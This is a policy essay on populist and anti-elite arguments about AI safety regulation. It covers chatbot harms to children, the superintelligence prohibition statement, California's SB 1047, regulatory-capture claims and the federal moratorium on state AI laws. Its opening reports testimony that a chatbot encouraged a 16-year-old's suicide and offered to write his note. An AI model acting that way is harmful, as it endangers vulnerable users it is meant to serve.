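In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee about their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at 16. Woolf reports that Matthew Raine testified that a chatbot had encouraged Adam and offered to write his suicide note. The family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death. Megan Garcia also testified. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself at 14 after forming an attachment to an AI companion that imitated a fictional character.

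The parents' argument needs fewer assumptions than the others, since people can accept it without believing a forecast or thinking that the rich are corrupt. It concerns particular children and companies, and a court can examine the messages. By the definition of populism used here, a parent who sues a company isn't making a populist argument.

Politicians can turn it into one. In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, a 2026 essay in First Things, Hawley retells both families' stories and says that harmful conversations with children are often "part of the business strategy". As evidence, he cites leaked Meta guidelines that permitted "sensual" chats with minors. The guidelines are good evidence against Meta, but Meta didn't make either boy's chatbot.

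Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, made the argument about consent when she told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". She had helped pass a state law protecting children from AI and was angry that Congress might override it.

### Where catastrophic risk comes in

Catastrophic risk was once a minor part of Sanders's argument and is now central to it. In an April article for The Nation, Sanders (2026) listed many dangers, including job losses and higher electric bills, and ended by asking whether AI could pose "an existential threat to humanity itself". By September he was calling for an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), his reason was that the companies' own leaders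 had admitted they were losing control.

Hawley worries more about everyday harms. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that when asked in February 2026 about AI's risks, Hawley put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list", and that he later called child safety the most immediate concern. The Humans First letter falls somewhere in between, warning about bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, which could kill a great many people without any AI escaping human control.

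Some critics of the companies use "existential" in another sense. Roger McNamee, a technology investor turned critic, told Woolf that statistical processing of old data could never threaten humanity's existence, and that companies began talking about doom to make their products look revolutionary. The only route he could see to existential risk was mass unemployment followed by a bloody revolution. McNamee infers too much about what a system can do from how it works, since a statistical process could still help someone design a pathogen.

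The economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon in June 2025 that many of the industry's warnings were effectively marketing. Four months later, he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, since a company can exaggerate how close it is to a dangerous goal and still be wrong to pursue it.

Talk of extinction can lose Sanders support on the labor left. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and work, told Understanding AI that such talk was "alienating" to some people there. Many of them see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance, and suspect that anyone who calls it a superhuman mind is helping to sell it. The Philadelphia Inquirer likewise found that the safety movement's populist allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

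### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, released a much shorter text on October 22, 2025. The whole demand in Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
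- "strong public buy-in"

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers at the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The public could also sign. One copy of the statement shows 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute's open letters page lists 134,015.

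Someone who trusts experts can support the first condition, and someone who wants ordinary people to decide can support the second. Because both have to hold, scientists and the public each get a veto. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, whether public buy-in would be measured by a poll or a vote, or who would enforce the prohibition in other countries.

The statement also lets signers choose their reasons. Its short introduction mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and possible extinction, but the demand mentions none of them. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release, collected the signers' own explanations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate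 safety measures. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". If scientists one day agreed that superintelligence was safe, Russell would presumably accept it, but Moore might not.

Along with the statement, the institute released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Five percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by counting everyone outside the 5 percent. The 64 percent figure better measures support for the statement's proposal.

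### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next document is longer and covers far more subjects. In January 2026, the institute brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they entered the room. The institute's page for the meeting, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), lists people from Bannon's podcast, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the labor movement and several AI safety groups. The organizers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. One organizer, Emilia Javorsky, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such meetings.

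The result, published on March 4, has 33 principles under five headings. Future of Life Institute's own copy of the declaration repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree and the public approves. It also calls for:

- an off-switch on powerful AI systems
- tests of chatbots for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts
- labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work
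- no legal personhood for AI
- criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children

The public version, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists Bannon, Beck, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Bengio, Garcia and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals among its endorsers. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Anyone could apply to join them, and the list also includes entries such as Travel Lemming and Snowgorilla Media, so its length is weak evidence of political strength.

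Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle won the approval of 94 percent of attendees. The wording helped, because signatories of the institute's copy "agree with the spirit" of the principles, which leaves them free to dislike the details. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that some of the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before becoming policy.

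Many of the declaration's principles also state a goal without saying who should achieve it or how. One is that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly". Sanders would do this by giving the public a half stake in the big AI companies. Hawley, who calls a universal basic income "a hollow answer", would protect people's jobs instead. Supporters of either plan could sign the declaration and still disagree for years over tax law.

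Another principle is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". Two months after endorsing this, Humans First asked Trump to require AI testing by executive order. The group could answer that a safety test doesn't transform society, though a company that had to cancel a product because of one might disagree.

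Another press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 83 percent of people in a poll agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, a statement few people seem likely to reject. It also announces up to $8 million of advertising in five states. Allen, who attended the meeting, told Nguyen that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that a document could only inspire one.

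### What the public did not agree to

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the consent argument in Hardin's release on superintelligence: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." But nobody held a vote on electricity, cars or the internet either, and few people think the government should have stopped all three. If a lack of consent were enough to justify restricting a technology, it would justify restricting most inventions.

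The argument is stronger when the harm would be very large or impossible to undo, because the public couldn't try the technology and then change its mind. It is therefore a better argument for prohibiting superintelligence than for banning self-driving trucks.

AI companies could also point out that people choose to use chatbots. That choice justifies some risks to the users themselves, if they are adults who understand what they are using, but it doesn't justify the harm to a paralegal who loses her job because her employer bought the software, or to anyone who dies in an attack planned using AI.

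### Distrust of companies and trust in experts

People with technical knowledge would have to carry out the inspections Hawley wants. But in his First Things essay, he attacks the early 20th-century writers who wanted experts to run a complex economy in the public's name. He says Silicon Valley now makes the same offer, and he rejects both: "A country governed by experts is not self-governing." He also describes a progressive elite and a corporate donor class who sit on the same boards, fund each other's foundations and "marry each other's children". Opponents of regulation could say nearly the same about AI safety experts who are connected through funding, employment and marriage.

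Distrust of companies doesn't seem to extend automatically to regulators. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents still preferred government authorities to technology firms. But the Austrian survey linked hostility to scientists with less support for expert decisions, so a speaker who attacks "experts" along with "oligarchs" risks reducing support for the inspectors too.

One way around the problem is to rely less on inspectors. Hawley favors criminal penalties, lawsuits and rules written by Congress, which depend more on voters' trust in juries and elected politicians than on their trust in an agency. These tools suit harms to children better than catastrophic risk, because a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed millions.

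Anti-elite speakers also depend on elites for their evidence. Sanders introduced his data center bill by citing "people who know a lot more about this issue than I do". Hawley supports his forecast of mass unemployment with "what the tech titans openly tell us", including one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

Using an opponent's admission against him is consistent, but it persuades only if the admission hurts him. An AI company's prediction that AI will replace half of junior office workers may frighten voters while also convincing investors that the company's product is very valuable. Warnings from Bengio and Russell mostly avoid this problem because they are university professors.

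Bannon has a harder time presenting AI developers as both incompetent and dangerous. In Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025), a transcript from a liberal watchdog, he calls AI's "boy geniuses" completely incompetent outside "a very narrow area of tech". He avoids contradicting himself because building dangerous AI falls within that area. But a listener who remembers only the charge of incompetence has little reason to believe these people are about to build something smarter than humanity.

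A speaker is safest saying which experts she distrusts and why. For example, an engineer who owns company stock has a financial interest that an independent tester should not have. Even then, Merkley's experiment with populist rhetoric suggests that some listeners will miss the distinction.

### Hostility and violence

This rhetoric could encourage hostility toward people who work on AI, or even violence. A listener who believes that a few men are about to ruin or kill everyone for money, and that the government has taken their side, might conclude that voting is too slow to stop them. Bannon called the leaders of the AI race horsemen of the apocalypse, then immediately said of the race, "It must be stopped." Allen told Salon that he doubts Bannon meant the horsemen literally, but Bannon's audience didn't hear that explanation.

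Warnings that aren't populist carry some of the same risk. In March 2026, about 200 people joined a march in San Francisco that Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the marchers, "This technology threatens everybody's life."

The protesters, however, were asking for a pause that would apply only if every company agreed to it. The march's main organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office, which endangered nobody but the strikers. Four months later, a journalist asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, if he would support a pause that every other company joined, and he said "I think so." The strike may have had nothing to do with his answer, but supporters can at least see a lawful way to get such an answer.

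Defenders of strong language can also say that people who sincerely believe in a grave danger ought to warn others, because the public can't respond through politics to a danger hidden from it. This justifies describing the danger, but not calling the builders demonic. The case for a testing law depends on what an AI model could do, so speakers could drop the insults without weakening it. A violent attack by someone who had listened to Bannon wouldn't prove that Bannon caused it, since investigators would still have to separate his influence from the attacker's other beliefs and troubles. But speakers don't need that proof to stop calling their opponents monsters.

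## The anti-elite case against AI safety regulation

Opponents of AI safety regulation also accuse a self-serving elite of misleading the public. They don't all mean the same elite, and their three most common arguments lead to different policies.

| Argument | The elite | What it gains from fear of AI | What should follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory capture | Large AI companies | Rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Fewer rules, and no licenses |
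| Donor network | Wealthy donors and the experts they pay | Control over a technology that other people want to use freely | Lawmakers should stop relying on these experts |
| Doom as marketing | AI companies and their investors | Publicity, investment and less scrutiny of present harms | Stricter rules on present harms |

Investors and their political allies usually make the capture and donor-network arguments, while the marketing argument is more common on the left. An investor and a union organizer can therefore both dismiss a warning about catastrophe but disagree about almost everything else in AI policy.

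### Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, made the best-known version of the capture argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a story that economists tell about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, because they would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and from open models, which anyone can download and modify.

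The argument has four steps:

1. Complying with a rule takes a smaller share of a large company's budget than of a small one's.
2. Large AI companies therefore gain from rules that they can afford and their rivals can't.
3. Sincere campaigners frighten the public, and the companies then shape the law.
4. The law ends up protecting the companies.

Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, as evidence for the last two steps. He says its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and that the same banks are now much larger. But a bank can grow and also become less likely to fail, so growth alone doesn't show that the law failed to make banks safer.

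He also says the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", so the capture argument doesn't depend on AI being harmless. Someone could accept all four steps and still want a safety law, as long as it didn't favor the biggest companies.

Andreessen also argues that AI won't decide to kill anyone, because it is not alive and has no goals. Yet he accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do bad things. A terrorist using a chatbot could cause a catastrophe even if the chatbot had no goals.

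He had some reason to suspect the large companies. Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had recommended licenses for AI systems above a certain level of capability, although Altman said he too opposed regulatory capture. The argument fits licensing best, because a company that can't get a license can't compete at all.

### Donors and credentialed experts

Andreessen makes the donor-network argument in the same essay. He calls concern about AI risk a "cult" with wealthy donors, who until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He says professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". He also attacks "coastal elites", though in that passage he means people who want to limit what chatbots may say, not people who fear extinction.

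In October 2023, Marc Andreessen widened the attack in a manifesto published by his venture capital firm, a16z. He lists "existential risk" as one of the names used for a 60-year campaign against technology. He also names "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" as an enemy, calling it "unelected, and unaccountable". Fortune (2023) described the manifesto's opening words, "We are being lied to", as "ur-populist", and suggested that anyone who had watched Silicon Valley would find its complaint about insulated know-it-alls amusing.

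The manifesto is hostile to experts but only partly populist, because Andreessen would leave decisions to markets and to "the people with actual information" rather than to the public. In practice, this gives engineers and investors a great deal of power. He comes closer to populism in the June essay, where he tells supporters of strict limits on AI that most people in the world don't share their ideology.

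The claim about donors is partly true, since Open Philanthropy has made large grants for work on AI risk. In October 2023, Politico reported that it was also funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics worried that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. Congressional offices have long taken fellows paid by scientific societies and foundations, so the arrangement wasn't unusual. But a legislator with only one adviser on AI may not realize how much that adviser's views differ from those of other specialists.

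Andreessen goes further and says that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. But many of these people were worried about AI before anyone would pay them to be, some of them for years, and donors chose them because of those worries. Donors can still distort a debate by choosing people this way, because a field that mostly hires worried people will mostly produce papers about AI's dangers, even if every author is sincere.

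Andreessen is also careless about whom he accuses. In his essay, he claims that universities pay people to attack AI. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the supporting links to a Stanford project whose researchers had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

### What SB 1047 required

In 2024, California nearly adopted a law that would have tested the capture argument in practice. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other advocacy groups sponsored it. Both houses passed it in late August.

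The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered developers who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning one of these models, which means training it further on new data. They would have had to:

- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down any copies they controlled
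- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a version with the secrets removed
- test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and not release it if it did
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue them

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an act by an AI that would be a crime if a human did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

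SB 1047 did not create a license. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, a supporter who read the whole text, called the bill "the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

### Small developers and open models

Business groups said SB 1047 would hurt startups. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, includes their objections. The California Chamber of Commerce warned that developers would face liability for misuse they couldn't foresee or block, which would discourage them from releasing open models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". It argued that special treatment for the largest existing models, and for models built on them, would leave fewer new companies training their own models.

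The committee answered that the requirements were "not onerous" and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. If compliance cost a hypothetical $2 million per model, it would add 40 percent to the cost of training a $5 million model, but less than 2 percent to the cost of training one that the bill covered. The first step of Andreessen's argument is correct, but a size threshold makes the argument much weaker.

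In the same example, a startup that spent just over $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would still pay nearly 20 percent more. The June version was worse for such companies because its fine-tuning threshold measured only computing operations. Legislators added the $10 million minimum cost later.

The objection about open models was stronger. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, supporters replied that developers could still release open models after testing them. The committee added that nobody would have to build a "kill switch" into models that other people downloaded, because the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled.

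But a developer would still have had to consider what other people might turn its model into, a problem the committee recognized in its analysis. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behavior after roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that number. Somebody could therefore remove an open model's safeguards with very little training, and the committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the model's safety. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead of the "reasonable assurance" in the June version, which helped, but courts would have had to decide what care was reasonable for a model that anyone could alter.

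This mattered most to Meta, the large American developer best known for releasing open models. It could also have affected startups that the bill didn't cover. If Meta had stopped releasing its models in response, a five-person company that had built its product on one would have lost access to future versions.

### Which companies wanted the bill

Most large AI companies did not support SB 1047, which counts against the claim that they were using fear to get it passed. ThePrint reports that Google and Meta raised concerns in letters to Wiener, and that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development. OpenAI (2024) formally opposed it, arguing that Congress should regulate advanced models because of their importance to national security. OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state.

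Wiener answered that OpenAI hadn't criticized "a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. Two former OpenAI researchers also criticized the company's opposition in a letter, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

Anthropic first offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. The amendments eliminated a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also supported the bill.

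Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit Andreessen's account well, because a bootlegger should want heavier rules and Anthropic asked for lighter ones. But Anthropic did have something to gain, since a law can help a company by making its competitors do what it already does. Anthropic wrote in its letter that the bill required safety plans similar to those that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and that some other companies still had none. Those competitors were developers with $100 million to spend on a model, so startups had little to fear from this advantage.

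Groups on both sides had financial backers. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit linked to the bill's lead sponsor, had received grants from Open Philanthropy, and the trade associations opposing the bill get much of their money from member companies. But neither side consisted only of people with a stake in AI. The committee's list of supporters includes the state council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation, along with AI safety student groups at Harvard and MIT. The opponents included trade groups for land title companies and suppliers of road barricades, and probably few of their members planned to train a $100 million model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if legislators amended it.

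Another difficulty for the donor-network argument is that donors couldn't impose the law, although they helped pay for the campaign. Elected politicians voted for the bill, and the state Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it would apply the same strict standards to a large model whether people used it for something risky or something basic.

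His first reason was that the bill left small models alone, whereas the trade groups had complained that it would burden small developers. He never mentions startups or open models in his message. He also disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) had asked for one, as had several of California's Democrats in Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Newsom opens his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Michigan Public (2024) took him to be worried about burdening these companies during a global race. He could have feared losing large employers without believing that they secretly wanted regulation.

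Newsom then convened experts to advise the state, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. KQED reports that the bill would make the biggest AI companies disclose their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, and that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. Anthropic praised the bill for exempting startups. Some opponents evidently had concerns beyond protecting small developers. According to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill even though it applied only to AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

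### Sacks against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, shortly after SB 53 became law, David Sacks revived the capture argument from the White House, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

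Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. 404 Media quotes Clark describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. His language was meant to make readers take AI seriously, and it is easy to see why an opponent of regulation called it fear-mongering.

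Sacks's argument about startups was weaker. SB 53 didn't apply to them, and Anthropic sells its models to startups, so it would lose customers if they failed. His claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state AI regulation is also hard to defend. SB 1047 had other sponsors, and Anthropic gave it only hesitant support after asking for changes. State legislators also had plenty of their own reasons to regulate AI. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills on specific, known risks.

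Clark called the attack "perplexing", and The Decoder reports that he described Anthropic as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei rejected the accusations and stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company.

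A more careful critic could drop the claim about startups and say that Anthropic has unusual influence over the rules it will have to follow. This would be fair, since legislators changed SB 1047 in response to its requests, and Anthropic's 2026 draft bill raises the same concern. The criticism would also apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta, which lobbied against SB 1047, and to investors such as Andreessen.

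### Doom as marketing

Critics on the left often read sentences like Clark's as advertising. A company that calls its product a mysterious creature makes it sound much more powerful than ordinary software. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Frightening claims make AI look powerful.
2. Investors and customers pay more for powerful technology.
3. Politicians who worry about extinction have less time for surveillance, biased software and lost jobs.
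4. The companies therefore profit twice, from the publicity and from weaker rules on the harm they do now.

Sacks would agree that Clark's essay served Anthropic's interests, but he would draw the opposite conclusion about regulation. Andreessen also made a version of the marketing argument, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who had expressed guilt about building the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen suggested that AI developers who warn about their own work are also boasting.

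The first two steps are plausible, and an investor could easily hear a warning about superhuman AI as a sales pitch. But marketing can't explain where the warnings came from, because people on the Extropians' mailing list were worrying about superhuman AI in the 1990s, when no company had a chatbot to sell. It also doesn't explain why people outside the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio, repeat them. And marketing seems an unlikely motive for the open letter that a group of current and former OpenAI employees published in June 2024, which warned of possible human extinction and said AI companies had strong financial incentives "to avoid effective oversight".

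The third step, that catastrophe displaces present harms, doesn't fit what happened in California. Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophe and signed the ones about known risks. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI said that Congress should deal with the gravest dangers but that states could pass laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring. A company using warnings of catastrophe to avoid rules on present harms would hardly have suggested those laws. Critics could reasonably answer that state laws on deepfakes barely burden OpenAI, and that California is unusual. Congress passes fewer bills, so one subject could more easily crowd out another there.

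### What a motive can show

All three arguments rely on motives. A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Suppose Dana, the voter who heard a biologist on the radio, thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Then the company's engineer warns her about it. She guesses that he would warn her 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because fear is good for business.

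By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, his warning should raise her estimate from 20 to about 27 percent:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

If a biologist with nothing to gain would raise a false alarm only 10 percent of the time, the same warning from him should raise her estimate to about 69 percent. The engineer's motive makes his warning much less informative, but it would be a sign of safety only if he were more likely to warn her when there was no danger than when there was.

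The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, points out that Andreessen's firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before he turned to AI. An investor in AI companies would probably call AI safe whether or not it was, so Dana learns little from hearing him say it. Andreessen writes that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives. Safety tests and outside audits are useful partly because they give Dana evidence other than the speaker's character.

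### Officials, voters and billionaires

The claim that safety rules serve an elite has won more support in government than among the public. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, fewer voters agreed with the statements by Sacks and Andreessen than with Hawley's attack on a rich elite. These statements weren't about regulatory capture, so they are an imperfect test of that claim. But most Americans told Annenberg they wanted more regulation of AI, which suggests few see regulation mainly as a plot by the companies.

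One likely reason is that the capture argument treats startup founders as ordinary people. Officials care about startups because these companies bring jobs and tax revenue, and might move elsewhere. In a letter that OpenAI quoted, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California called high-tech innovation "the economic engine that drives California's prosperity". Most voters have never worked for an AI startup, and a founder with $20 million from investors may look to them like another member of the elite. Officials also spend more time than voters do with lobbyists, who can explain how a fine-tuning threshold would affect their clients.

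It is less clear that the anti-elite part of the argument persuaded officials. Lofgren and Newsom talked about innovation, which is an ordinary economic concern. Sacks made the full accusation, but he was a venture capitalist before he entered the White House and may have brought the idea with him.

Andreessen could be right about regulatory capture, and Dustin Moskovitz about catastrophic risk, regardless of their wealth, but billionaire funding makes it harder for either to pose as the people's defender against a wealthy few. Peresman and colleagues found that voters with populist attitudes are quick to suspect bias, and these voters have grounds to suspect both sides, especially now that rival AI interests are funding super PACs. This probably hurts the donor-network argument most, because people who learn to ask who funds the experts may start asking the same about the experts' critics.

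## The fights over blocking state AI laws

Congress had passed very few AI rules by 2025, so anyone who wanted less AI regulation in the United States had to contend with state laws. Supporters of preemption argued that companies couldn't follow a different set of rules in every state, and that the country would fall behind China if they had to try. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, lists nearly 100 state AI laws in force that July and nearly 1,000 more pending.

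Supporters of preemption tried to block these laws through two bills in 2025, then through a presidential order, and then through a bipartisan draft that offered safety rules in return. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither preemption nor the safety rules.

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* reports that House Republicans quietly added a ten-year version to Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, and passed the bill that month by 215 votes to 214.

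Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she would have voted no if she had known about the moratorium. The margin was so small that switching her vote would have defeated the bill. Republican leaders would probably have dropped the moratorium rather than let the bill fail, so it survived in the House partly because members didn't notice it.

The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but according to Inside Privacy, the moratorium had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which limits such bills to budget matters. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. Under his committee's version, states would have had to stop regulating AI for ten years to get a share of $500 million in new broadband funds.

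This change created new opponents. Axios (2025) reports that advocacy groups warned states they could lose access to the whole $42 billion broadband program, not just the new $500 million. A senator from a rural state could now oppose the moratorium to protect broadband funding, regardless of their views on AI.

Republicans in state government objected too. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. Their letter, quoted by Woolf, endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but rejected a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Texas state senator Angela Paxton also wrote an open letter. The Texas legislature meets every two years and had just finished its session, so it could not have responded to the moratorium until 2027. Paxton said she wanted Texas to remain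 a "light touch" state. She and the governors were defending the states' right to regulate AI but did not necessarily want much regulation.

According to The Markup (2025), Republican senators objected over deepfakes, threats to jobs and the rights of state governments. Axios (2025) reports that some also thought their states already had valuable AI laws.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Cruz could lose only three Republican votes. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and Democrats opposed the moratorium, so a fourth Republican would give an amendment to remove it the 51 votes it needed. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already rebelled. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who also opposed the moratorium, could be the fourth.

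Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and add some exemptions. Cruz said that Trump supported the deal and that it protected children and artists. Those protections mattered to Blackburn, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect people from being imitated by AI.

The deal lasted about a day. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that Congress couldn't leave "these tech bros" without regulation for a decade. Consumer and children's advocacy groups attacked what they called a loophole in the compromise. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying in a statement quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

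It is hard to know how much of this was Bannon's doing, because he and the children's groups pressured Blackburn at the same time, and she had criticized technology companies for years. But they may have needed to change only one senator's mind.

### How 51 votes became 99

Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. The amendment passed 99 to 1, and even Cruz voted for it.

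The 47 members of the Democratic caucus and the four Republicans already named could have removed the moratorium on their own. The other 48 Republican votes are weak evidence of what those senators wanted, because the moratorium was going to lose anyway. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied against it, told Woolf that by the middle of the night everyone had realized "the votes weren't there". Cruz said that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

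Republicans had good reasons to join the winning side. A vote to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing, and an opponent could have used it in a campaign advertisement. Removing the moratorium also helped the budget bill, Trump's main piece of legislation, because some conservatives had been uncomfortable voting for it with the AI provision included. Each of their votes mattered, since the Senate passed the bill later that day by only 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The only senator who voted to keep the moratorium was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring and opposed the whole bill.

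Some of the 99 senators also opposed this moratorium but not preemption in general. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls and deepfakes but said the vote would let senators work together on "a new federal framework". Blackburn wanted Congress to first pass national laws on children's safety and privacy, which she expected to override state ones.

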